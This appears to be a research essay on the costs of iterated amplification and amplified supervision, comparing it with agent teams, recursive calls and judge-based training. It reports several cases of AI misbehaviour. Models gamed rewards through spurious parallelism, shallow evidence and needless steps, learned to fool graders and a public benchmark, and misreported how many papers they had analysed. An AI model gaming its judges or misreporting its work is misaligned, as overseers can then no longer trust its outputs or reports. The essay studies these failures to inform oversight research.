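Prices can also fall because a developer accepts a lower margin, so a fivefold price cut doesn't prove a fivefold cut in compute. Anthropic has been a little more specific, saying that a lower price and better efficiency together made Claude Opus 5.5 about 40% cheaper per task than Opus 5, and that the company preserved its margins.

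#### Ord's argument

Ord thinks the move from training to inference changes the economics of AI, because a developer that gets an improvement from inference pays for it again on every use. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a system two generations beyond GPT-4, with each generation worth about a hundredfold increase in compute. If all of that improvement came from inference, the system would cost 10,000 times as much to run, so work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. He thought the price would then fall, and that the system would spread through society as it fell rather than immediately on release.

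He also argued that reinforcement learning is not an easy solution, because it mainly teaches models to use longer outputs well and itself uses compute inefficiently. He cited two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, about 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from around 20% to 80%. In the other, about 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from around 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. On a logarithmic scale, matching the first gain would take two such increases, or 10,000 times the training compute.

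#### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that the cost is real at first but may not last. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Each token had become more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall over a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5–10 a year. At those rates, Ord's $10,000 an hour would take four to six years to fall to $1.

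Developers contribute to the decline by distilling large models into smaller ones, training models to reason more concisely and finding more efficient ways to run them. New chips also contribute by doing more computation per dollar. Epoch AI cautions that below some size, a model may be unable to act as a capable agent however well its developer distils it. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so measured prices may have fallen faster than the price of real work.

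Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the charts contain few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one experiment, an improved method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would make training about as effective as inference and reduce the 10,000-fold increase to about 100-fold. The experiment used far less compute than o1, so it is weak evidence about frontier models, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to the slope.

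#### Prices per task

The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Epoch AI follows the price of a fixed result over time and Ord is more concerned with the price of the best result available. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found support for both in a large dataset of benchmark running costs. The price of a given level of performance had fallen remarkably fast, but much of the improvement in the best performance had required more expensive models.

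Ord says a person would charge less than $5 to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. If we take the price as $5, o3 cost about 600 times as much as a person in late 2024, and Opus 4.8 now costs about an eighth as much as a person.

Frontier models keep taking on longer tasks, so total spending per task is a poor guide to whether they are becoming more expensive relative to human workers. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord proposed using an hourly cost, based on the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Its hourly cost is the price of completing a task of that length, divided by the length. If one model does two-hour tasks for $10 and its successor does eight-hour tasks for $40, spending per task has quadrupled but the hourly cost is still $5. If the successor's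 tasks cost $160 each, the hourly cost has risen to $20, and the model has become more expensive relative to human workers even though it can do longer tasks.

Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially. By contrast, Redwood Research concluded that, across successive frontier models, the cost of a task at each model's time horizon had not increased relative to what a person would charge. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones were no more expensive relative to the human cost. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

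As Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains, getting better results by spending a larger share of what a person would cost for the same task works only until the person is cheaper, while doing larger tasks at the same share can continue indefinitely. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of the second kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Redwood's measurements are the better guide for software tasks, where METR's data are strongest, but they don't show what happens on work that is harder to check.

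### An overhead that returns with every model

Although a customer with a fixed task can wait for the price to fall, a developer supervising its newest model needs the supervision before release, when running that model is most expensive. The developer faces this high cost again with each new generation of models.

This is probably manageable for the training targets. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so a developer may have only a couple of months to recover what it spent on a model. But in the earlier example, distilling a tree of 781 calls paid for itself after about 31,000 questions, which a popular model would answer very quickly.

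Evaluation is more difficult, because its overhead depends on whether checking gets cheaper faster than the work it checks. Take the earlier case of an evaluation that uses five times the compute of a trajectory, on 2% of trajectories, for an overhead of 10%. Suppose a year passes, and the new model's trajectories cost as much as the old one's did because its tasks have grown:

- If last year's ability is still enough for checking, Epoch AI's slower rate cuts the cost of an evaluation to a fifth, and the overhead falls to 2%.
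- If the harder tasks also need a second level of splitting, each evaluation takes 31 calls instead of 6, and the overhead returns to about 10%.
- If the helpers must be copies of the newest model, as in iterated amplification, the fivefold saving disappears and the overhead rises to about 52%.

Falling prices therefore help most when older, cheaper models can do the checking. Iterated amplification loses much of that advantage by design, because its helpers improve along with the model they train.

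A fixed percentage of compute costs more each year if total spending grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold each year. At the rate of early 2026, 10% of the company's research compute cost about $1.2 billion a year. With fourfold growth, the same share would cost almost $5 billion a year by early 2027. Epoch AI also expects that a shortage of compute would raise the price of frontier access while everyday users move to smaller models. A developer would then be running its most expensive evaluations on the same chips that customers were bidding the most to use.

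## Whether these products resemble amplification

A lead agent that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results does much the same job as amplification's overseer. If the products are similar enough to amplification, customers are already paying for it, and the cost objection is largely answered. But their sales are much weaker evidence against that objection if the products leave out whatever was supposed to make amplification safe.

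The comparison depends on who chooses how to split the task, whether a person could endorse each step, what signal trains the parts, and whether the developer trains the model on the improved output. The table leaves out multi-sample inference because it attempts the whole task each time instead of splitting it.

| | Iterated amplification | Long reasoning | Agent teams | Recursive calls on long inputs |
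|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | A person, or a model that imitates one | The model | The lead agent | The model, by writing code |
| Could a person endorse each step | Yes, by design | Often readable, but nobody has to approve it | Instructions and reports are readable, but much of the work stays out of sight | The code is readable, but there may be too many calls to check |
| What trains the parts | The overseer's judgment | Mostly whether the final answer is right | The outcome of the task, in the best-documented case | No special training, or imitation of a larger model |
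| Distilled into a single run | Yes | Possibly | In research, but developers disclose little | No, the model learns to keep making the calls |

### Who splits the task

In the 2018 design, a person asks subquestions one at a time and can choose each one after seeing the previous answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the model might eventually find useful subquestions itself. A product in which a model splits the question could therefore still count as amplification, provided the model learned how to split questions from people or from a system they had reason to trust.

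In current products, the model decides how to divide a task. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the code editor Cursor each have a main agent that breaks up the task as it goes and has tools for creating subagents. Each subagent gets its own context, instructions and short list of permitted tools. Under the definition of an agent swarm in *SwarmBench* (2026), the set of subagents is not fixed in advance, and the lead agent picks each one's role, underlying model and tools during the run. Anthropic's engineers have more influence over Claude's research feature, because they wrote rules for how many subagents each kind of question should get.

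Research systems that call themselves on parts of a long input resemble amplification most closely in form. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the input outside the model's context window and gives the model little more than the input's length and opening words. The model then writes a program that reads pieces of the input, sends them to further model calls and saves the answers. The 2018 paper proposed something similar for questions about long texts, such as a hundred-page design document. The overseer would look at small parts as needed and break the question into ones that depend on less and less of the text.

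Splitting the input this way can bring large gains. On a test with questions about pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100 at 16 cents a task. With the input stored outside its context, but no further model calls, it scored 43.9 at 69 cents. With up to three levels of calls, it scored 76.0 at 39 cents. The price probably fell because the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the subquestions.

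More levels of recursion don't always help. On questions about collections of code, the score rose from 58 without calls to 66 with two levels, then fell back to 58 with three. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two open models, found that deeper recursion could produce redundant calls, long delays and runaway token use. These systems are weak evidence that anyone can yet run the deep trees that amplification might need for its hardest questions.

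### Whether a person could endorse each step

Agents in a team usually communicate in ordinary language, so people can read much of what passes between them. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a research system in which the main agent gives each subagent a brief with a limited objective, the relevant evidence and any constraints still to be met. The subagent returns a report with findings, citations and remaining uncertainties. One verifier checks each report and sends failures back for more work, and another checks the final answer. A person could read and object to any of these briefs and reports. But the subagent's raw work never reaches the main agent, so someone who reads only the main agent's record sees the conclusions without most of the work behind them.

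In amplification, the overseer's judgment determines what the model learns, so readable steps are not enough. In this research system, the verifiers do the checking, and the work can continue without anyone agreeing with a brief.

The number of steps also makes it difficult for a person to approve the work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, cites Moonshot AI's report that its Kimi K2.6 model can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps on one task. A person who spent 30 seconds on each step would need about 33 hours to review a single run. Reviewing 2% of the steps would take 40 minutes, which a developer might accept for some training data but not for every customer's request. The survey also cites a warning from Anthropic itself that subagents make it harder for users to understand and steer a task in progress.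 None of the 84 works the survey collected made this kind of steerability a training objective.

### Christiano's 2023 argument and the reply

In 2023 Christiano argued that language model agents of this kind are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He meant systems made of model calls that each solve a task people can understand, joined by interfaces people can also understand. Such a system pursues a goal by taking individual steps that a person would rate highly, so its developer doesn't have to specify a measurable goal that the system might learn to game.

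Weaker models can also reach a given level of capability when they work this way. Christiano expected this to reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, because he thought the risk depended on the complexity of the model that training optimises as a whole. He thought that, at a fixed level of capability, the world is safer if it relies more on agents and less on larger models. He also considered reasoning and decomposition the most plausible way to build trusted superhuman systems from weaker ones, which is close to the original hope for amplification.

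One commenter thought this definition of an agent was too narrow and that the field was moving away from it. They knew of no natural task on which giving a subproblem to a separate process did better than good prompting. They expected developers to instead train agents end to end, using reinforcement learning in complicated environments, with the agents doing more of their planning internally. The commenter considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop, because the resulting agents would be hard to audit or align. Another participant cited Voyager as a counterexample, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well with the help of the software around the model.

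The commenter proposed a bet on how far transparent task-splitting and simple, understandable interfaces would account for what language models can do. Christiano was willing to bet and made some predictions:

- The gap between an immediate answer and one that uses written reasoning, tools or decomposition would keep growing.
- There was about a 50% chance that decomposition which hides context from the parts would obviously help about as much as written reasoning does.
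- Models trained end to end would still use superficially understandable steps and split tasks into pieces that people can understand.

He also guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked.

Written reasoning and tools have become far more valuable, as Christiano expected, but much of the gain has come from the sort of training the commenter predicted. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes a progression from rewards based on people's preferences to rewards for answers that a program can verify, then to reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and then to agents that use tools over many turns. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average.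 When the score depends only on the final answer, the model can reach it by any route. In OpenAI's charts for o1, such training roughly doubled a mathematics score, which is more than a marginal gain.

The commenter's doubts about decomposition now look too strong. The recursive systems did much better on some long inputs, and in tests with equal token budgets, teams did better at financial analysis, though not at planning with dependent steps. Christiano's 50% prediction has arguably come true for work that divides easily but remains doubtful for other work.

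### Delegation learned from outcomes

The best-documented commercial example of learned delegation is Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in early 2026. The Kimi team says the model can direct up to 100 subagents "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains how the model learns to do this.

The developers chose tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources, and didn't tell the model to use subagents. The lead agent could use tools itself or create subagents, which were frozen versions of the model from earlier in training. The developers trained only the lead agent to avoid dividing credit among the subagents, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did.

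The lead agent's reward was

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the result of the whole task. The developers added r_parallel, a reward for creating subagents, to keep the lead agent from learning to do everything itself. But the lead agent could earn that reward through "spurious parallelism", creating many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The r_finish term counters this by rewarding completed subtasks. The developers reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only r_perf counted.

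The developers also measured each run in "critical steps", which count the lead agent's steps and those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the lead agent takes one step to create ten subagents, and nine of them take 20 steps each while the tenth takes 50, the run has 231 steps but only 51 critical steps. Splitting the slow job evenly between two subagents would leave the total unchanged but cut the critical steps to 26. The measure therefore favors speed and does not directly penalize total compute. In broad searches, the team of agents was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Customers who pay for such a system may be paying for speed as much as for better answers.

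This training reverses the roles in amplification. In the 2018 scheme, a person's way of splitting questions sets the standard, and the helpers learn. In Kimi's scheme, the helpers stay fixed, and training on task outcomes shapes how the lead agent splits the work, which human judgment was supposed to guide.

Training on outcomes also brings back the gaming that Christiano hoped understandable agents would avoid. Spurious parallelism is one example. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes another in a search agent called QAgent. When its developers first rewarded it for answering questions correctly, it learned to select shallow, easily copied evidence instead of more informative documents. They then based the reward on whether a separate, frozen model could answer correctly from the documents QAgent found. An overseer who read the documents could have objected to the shallow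 ones directly, whereas training on outcomes corrects such a habit only if the habit makes the answers worse.

It is uncertain how far Kimi's case represents the industry. The survey of multi-agent training, which covers work up to May 2026, found no other company that had publicly disclosed using reinforcement learning to train its lead agent. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how they train Codex and Claude Code. Academic work suggests a similar pattern. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) first trained a small lead agent on examples, then used reinforcement learning to balance task success against other aims such as efficiency. Of the 51 works the survey classifies by type of reward, only two reward the process alone and 15 use a mixture. Even a reward for each step can come from an automatic check without human review.

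Kimi's customers therefore buy a product that has much of amplification's structure but a different source of guidance. Their spending helps answer the objection that nobody would pay to run many helpers, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay for an overseer to decide what counts as a good way to split a task or a good answer.

### The score that amplification lacks

A product trained with reinforcement learning can still resemble amplification. The 2018 paper allows for a reward based on the amplified system's judgment, and a commenter in the 2023 discussion, probably Christiano, recommended something similar. The commenter proposed using written reasoning and decomposition to improve performance, then distilling the result back into the model with process-based reinforcement learning. An overseer would evaluate each proposed action, possibly with help from AI assistants, and the reward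 wouldn't depend on the action's outcome. The commenter estimated that this would reduce the chance of a fatal competitive disadvantage by perhaps 30%, compared with distilling by imitation alone, at about the same risk. Another participant thought that changing the goal from imitation to approval was more likely to cause problems than using larger imitators.

Expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, resembles amplification more closely, and it shows the difference an external score makes. Ord explains in his Forethought essay that AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the moves its search had chosen and to predict who won each game, with the game's result serving as the external score. Within 72 hours of training, the program could win 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

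A flaw in AlphaGo Zero's search tends to lose games, and the results help correct it. Amplification has no such correction. If an overseer comparing two transit systems always forgets to ask about maintenance, the model will learn to give answers that ignore it, and the next round will start with helpers that ignore it too.

Success in mathematics and programming shows that alternating search with learning can work on tasks with automatic checks. It is not yet known whether it works when human judgment has to replace those checks.

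### Inference during training

Customers see only part of the inference that developers run. Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which answers users' requests, from inference during training, which helps produce the next model. A developer can use a reasoning model to write many proofs and programs, keep the ones that pass an automatic check, and add them to the next model's training data. Ord suggests that where no automatic check exists, as with essays, a model could revise its work several times and keep only the essays it rates highly for originality, insight and lack of errors.

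When Ord wrote his essay in early 2025, there were unconfirmed suggestions that OpenAI had used many runs of o1 to train o3. *Kimi K2.5* now documents a version of this for tasks involving images. The developers trained the model with outcome-based rewards, then used rejection sampling, keeping some of its attempts for a further round of fine-tuning and discarding others. They used the improved model in later stages of reinforcement learning. This resembles an amplify-and-distil loop, since the developer uses many runs to find good behaviour and then trains the model to produce it more readily. Deep Cogito advertises a broadly similar loop for text.

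This is better evidence than customers' bills about what amplification's training would cost, because the extra compute produces training data. If one attempt in ten passes a check, each accepted example takes ten attempts on average, while splitting a question once into five subquestions takes six calls. Attempts and calls can differ greatly in length, but generating amplification's training targets isn't obviously more expensive than what developers already do to improve capability.

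Amplification may cost more than these products because of how it decides which answers to keep. A program can check a proof or code cheaply, whereas amplification needs an overseer, or a good imitation of one, to judge how the subanswers fit together. A developer who already runs the loop could replace the automatic check with that judgment and keep most of the existing system. This would probably bring little benefit in mathematics and code, so the commercial case depends on tasks without a good automatic check.

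Inference during training is also hard to observe from outside. It has no list price, and Anthropic's accounts combine it with the rest of the company's research. Ord warned that developers could greatly improve their best models this way without anyone outside knowing. Outsiders also can't tell how much developers already spend on loops like this or whether any human judgment guides the loops.

### What distillation leaves behind

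Christiano's 2023 argument depends partly on being able to see how an agent divides its work. Iterated amplification may not keep that advantage. The decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", in the 2018 paper's words, and the model is free to work in another way. Christiano and colleagues saw this freedom as useful, because solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But the finished model could therefore be harder to inspect than today's agent teams, which at least produce briefs and reports. Any safety advantage would have to come from what the overseer taught the model, since users could no longer see the steps.

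Losing that structure may also reduce reliability. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same worked problems in two formats. One format put the whole solution in a single text, while the other gave each subproblem a separate context and passed only the answer back. With enough data, both models did well on problems like those in training. On solutions only modestly longer than the training examples, the single-text model's accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate.

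Yang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. For instance, an earlier result may happen to equal the final answer throughout the training data, and a model that can see that result may learn to copy it. Hiding the rest of the text from each call prevents this copying. Their experiment didn't test distillation, but a distilled model gets even less of the structure, because it has to go from question to answer without the intermediate steps. It could plausibly match the amplified system on familiar questions but fail on larger ones.

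If so, developers would have a commercial reason to keep separate calls in their products instead of distilling them away. Customers would get more reliable answers on large tasks and a record of how the system divided the work. They would also pay for the extra calls on every request, a cost that distillation was supposed to remove.

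## Whether amplified supervision can pay for itself

A developer with no interest in safety would still pay for amplified supervision if judging a model's outputs more carefully produced a model that customers preferred. The overhead would then be an ordinary product cost, and amplification would be what James Brady calls an alignment windfall. This is most plausible for work that a program can't check, where the quality of the judging limits what the model can learn.

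### How a better judge could raise capability

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the automatic checks used in mathematics and programming as unambiguous and hard to exploit. On other tasks, every reward is a proxy that a model can earn without reasoning any better.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and a judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. The model's average reward is

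f + p × (s − f)

If the judge's mistakes are random, they only slow training down. With s at 95% and f at 5%, each one-point increase in p raises the average reward by 0.9 points. With s at 70% and f at 30%, it raises the average reward by only 0.4 points, so the developer needs about five times as many attempts to detect the same improvement. The developer can buy a better judge or more attempts, whichever is cheaper.

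Consistent mistakes by the judge do more damage. Suppose the model gets 30% of hard questions right, so that an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.32 with the better judge. If that judge accepts a certain kind of persuasive wrong answer half the time, such answers earn 0.50, and training will teach the model to produce them. More attempts only make the model learn this faster. If a judge that uses more compute accepts these answers only 20% of the time, honest attempts earn more again, and the extra compute improves the model in a way that more training could not.

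### Scoring steps when the answer is known

Process supervision scores each step of a solution, while outcome supervision scores only the final answer. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found step-level feedback more effective, but people had to label 800,000 steps in solutions to just 12,000 problems. It used the judges trained on this feedback mainly to choose among finished solutions, so it leaves open whether using step-level scores in training is worth the cost.

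Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, using small language models and competition mathematics and giving each method the same compute. They cut each solution at five points and had the model complete it four times from each cut. If two of the four completions from the cut before a stretch of reasoning reach the right answer, and none from the cut after it do, that stretch loses half a point of credit.

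These extra finishes took up 91% of all the tokens the model generated. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, training with step scores made 50 updates, while training on final answers alone made 584. Training with step scores was 1.5 points more accurate after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points less accurate after the same number of tokens.

Counting tokens exaggerates the loss, because chips can generate many continuations at once more efficiently than they process training updates. An update with step scores took nearly 12 times as many tokens as an ordinary update but only about 4 times as much chip time. With equal chip time, the gap was 7.8 points. With one continuation per cut instead of four, the gap shrank to 2.2 points.

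Singh and colleagues did benefit from a kind of evaluation that uses much less compute. They had a small predictor estimate which problems the model would solve about half the time, and trained mostly on those. This required no extra generated tokens and raised one model's accuracy by 0.8 points and another's by 1.7.

The result gives serious reason to doubt that compute-heavy evaluation is worthwhile where an answer key exists, at least for models of up to 4 billion parameters. It matters less for amplification, because the step scores came from the same answer key as the ordinary scores. The step scores could help locate a mistake, but they added no information about which answers were right.

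Written feedback may be more useful than a score. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under ordinary outcome-based training and trained it further in a loop where a second model criticised each solution and the first revised it. The reward still depended on the final answer. The critic had learned by imitating a version of itself that could see a reference solution.

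After this training, the model did better even on its first attempt, with no critic present. Its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan describe the two kinds of training as using the same compute, but a step that includes criticism and revision probably uses more. This matters less because the ordinary training had already levelled off.

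The loop produced most of the gain even when the model criticised itself. Averaged over the two groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy was 23.7% before the loop, 29.8% with self-criticism and 31.2% with the trained critic. The trained critic added only 1.4 of the 7.5 points. It added more, about 4 points, when the model could also use criticism and revision at deployment, over 20 rounds.

### Judges that never see the answer

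Amplification has to work without an answer key. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, imitated this condition by withholding the key from the judge, and they spent more compute on checking. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each of about 64,000 mathematical solutions 16 times, for a total of just over a million checks. The researchers took the majority verdict on each step, then trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to give that verdict in a single run. This is a small amplify-and-distil loop for the judge, in which repeated checks by a model replace a person's way of splitting questions.

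On a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, the judge had an F1 score of 67.5, compared with 63.9 when it learned from single checks. (F1 here combines accuracy on sound solutions with accuracy on flawed ones.) A judge trained with access to the correct answers scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues say it did worse because the checker, when shown the answer, tended to approve flawed steps that led to a correct result.

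They then used the judges to train a model of 7 billion parameters. When trained with a judge that explained its verdicts, the model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when trained on the answer key and 34.5% before either kind of training. It averaged 44.1% when trained with a judge that marked the steps without explanation, even though that judge had been slightly better at finding mistakes. The judge's reasoning during training seems to have mattered more than how well it had scored at finding mistakes.

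The two sides of this comparison didn't use equal compute, because the judge was twice the size of the model it graded and wrote out an explanation for every attempt. With the same compute, the answer-key side could have trained for much longer. The model also learned to exploit some versions of the reward. When part of its score depended on the share of correct steps, it split simple operations into needless steps that were easy to get right.

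Training with a judge can also produce a better model than training with an answer key, because a judge can give partial credit. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), one task was working out a molecule's formula from a written code for its structure. Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge that had no access to the answer checker produced a better model than right-or-wrong scoring did, while a 14-billion-parameter judge only came close. The larger judge's scores more closely matched how far a wrong formula was from the right one. But ordinary fine-tuning reached about 94% on the same task, so a developer probably wouldn't have needed a judge.

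### Scaling up the checking of proofs

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are a better test, because a right answer at the end doesn't make the proof valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used expert grading as its standard. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a model learned to give the same grades along with a list of flaws. The model could earn full reward by giving the right grade and inventing the flaws, so DeepSeek trained a second judge, also from expert ratings, to check whether the flaws were real.

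With both judges, DeepSeek could spend more compute to correctly grade proofs that a single check would get wrong. If each check has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw, sixteen independent checks have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if each check also has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound proof, 56% of sound proofs will receive at least one objection. The second judge reviews the objections to remove the false ones. A proof gets a low grade only if enough objections survive this review, and gets full marks if none do. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

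The resulting labels train the next judge, and that judge trains the next proof-writing model, which writes harder proofs that again need more checking. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely. The process resembles amplification more than the other experiments do, because people set the standard, many model calls extend it to harder cases, and a single model learns the result.

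The trained model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 competition-style problems, though DeepSeek's own judge graded them. Experts graded its work on real competitions, including the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which it scored 118 out of 120. The best human score that year was 90. That result also used a lot of compute at deployment. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 4,096 checks, then wrote up to 512 revised proofs a round for up to 16 rounds.

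Shao and colleagues don't report how the model would have done if DeepSeek had used the checking compute for more training. But a developer who wants a model that writes sound proofs in ordinary language needs some way to judge them, and there is no obvious cheap one because these proofs have no answer key. DeepSeek paid for an expensive one to improve capability, which is good evidence that amplified supervision can pay for itself in one field. The automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, so the method has support where experts can still judge a proof, but nobody has tested it on proofs that experts can't judge.

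### Open-ended tasks

Most commercial work is closer to writing an essay than to proving a theorem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied a wide range of such requests. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, used those judges to train other models, and had the large model grade the results.

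The judges either gave a score at once, gave one with the help of a rubric (a list of criteria written for each request), or reasoned first:

| Judge | Reasoning per verdict | Agreement with the standard | Model trained under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | None | 87.8 | True score eventually fell |
| 14B, with rubric | None | 89.7 | True score eventually fell |
| 8B, low effort | 43 tokens | 79.9 | Severe exploitation of the judge |
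| 8B, medium effort | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
| 8B, high effort | 982 tokens | 89.3 | Highest true score |

The judge with a rubric agreed with the standard about as well as the high-effort judge, yet the model trained under it learned to exploit it. Agreement on a fixed set of answers evidently doesn't show how reliable a judge will be when a model is trained under it. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement score might pick the cheaper one and end up with a worse model.

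Liu and colleagues used four machines to train the model and another four to run the reasoning judge, which graded every attempt, so the hardware overhead was about 100%. Judges that compared answers in pairs made training take roughly six times as long on the same machines. Both figures are far above the 10% target for amplification, a target that depended on judging only a small sample of attempts.

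The extra spending also taught the model to write responses that didn't do what the user asked but persuaded the graders to give them high marks, as Liu and colleagues found when they read the highest-scoring outputs. The trick worked on the large model that served as the standard, and on GPT-4.1, which grades a popular public benchmark. On that benchmark, a model with only 8 billion parameters ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini at creative writing. The judge's extra reasoning had stopped cruder tricks from working, and the model then found one that also fooled much stronger judges.

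### Elicit as a commercial test

Elicit, the research assistant Brady gave as his example, has been selling decomposed reasoning for several years. Its 2025 Reports product searched for papers, screened them, and extracted the data, in a fixed order taken from systematic reviews. Elicit told users they could understand and edit every intermediate step.

Stronger models have changed this design but not replaced it. In 2026 the company's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning* that they had spent about a year rebuilding the product around agents. An agent now chooses the steps and writes them as a program in a small language that Elicit designed. The program then runs as written, so the 9,999th document goes through the same process as the fifth. Byun said the aim was to keep the transparency of the old system without losing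 the flexibility of newer models.

Stuhlmüller gave an example of what customers are supposed to be paying for. The company asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had analysed. The general-purpose models replied that they hadn't analysed all 100. He blames training that rewards how the output looks. He considers it an open question how much of the solution lies in checking outputs and how much in checking the process.

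Elicit still mentions process supervision in its recent marketing, and it argues that a systematic review can't meet the usual reporting standard unless the process behind it was sound. There seems to be demand for this. According to the podcast, Elicit works with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies, where some staff have to defend every claim about a drug to regulators and insurers.

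It is harder to establish how much better the answers are. On a test of advice about drug development, Elicit reports that its agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. Elicit built the test itself. It also doesn't give the compute or price of either answer, so we can't tell how much compute or money the 7.9-point gain took.

Decomposition has therefore survived in products, but it does less there than amplification needs. A program can guarantee that an agent opens every paper, with little compute beyond the reading itself, but not that the agent understands each paper correctly. The steps also run at deployment, for customers who want a record of them. Their payments show that they want work they can check, but give only an indirect reason to train models on expensive judgments.

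### Errors that buyers cannot see

The main objection to the windfall argument is that the market pays for supervision only up to the point where customers stop noticing the difference. The failure in Stuhlmüller's example was discovered as soon as someone asked, but amplification is meant for errors that people wouldn't find even if they looked.

Suppose a developer sells 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a serious error. Customers would notice 60 of these errors, and each one they notice costs the developer $200 in refunds and lost business. Supervision that removes these 60 errors is worth $12,000 to the developer, who will buy it if it costs $6,000. Removing the other 40 might cost another $4,000 and save customers $5,000 per error, or $200,000 in total, but it would earn the developer nothing.

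The incentive can be harmful, because a model trained to please its judges may replace visible errors with hidden ones. Roughly this happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A company that chose its models by the public benchmark would have preferred the one that had learned to fool the grader. The analogy is limited, because a person who read those outputs would have seen at once that they were useless, while a persuasive but mistaken comparison of two transit systems would be much harder to catch.

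Wu and Raghunathan saw a milder version of this with critics that had no special training. Over successive rounds of revision, the critics gave higher scores, but the accuracy of the solutions stayed about the same. A customer who could see only the scores would have thought the extra rounds were improving the solutions.

Better checking can reduce hidden errors. Rahman and colleagues trained a more accurate model using a judge that did not have the answers. But they could measure the 3.5-point improvement only because they had the answer key themselves, and a customer without one might never have noticed it.

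### Demand for reliability on long tasks

Defenders of the windfall argument can reply that some hidden errors show up in the finished work. An agent that takes 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, finishes without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. If the finished task is worth $1,000 and any mistake ruins it, the second agent is worth about $540 more per task. A customer who can't judge individual steps can still see whether the software runs or the accounts balance, and will pay for supervision that makes success more likely. As agents take on longer tasks, small gains in reliability per step become more valuable.

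The reply is strong for tasks that end in a clear success or failure, but a developer can train on the outcomes of those tasks without judging the steps. Training on outcomes was the better use of compute in Singh and colleagues' experiment, and even Wu and Raghunathan's loop based its reward on final answers. Demand for reliability could therefore grow a great deal without leading anyone to pay for amplified supervision.

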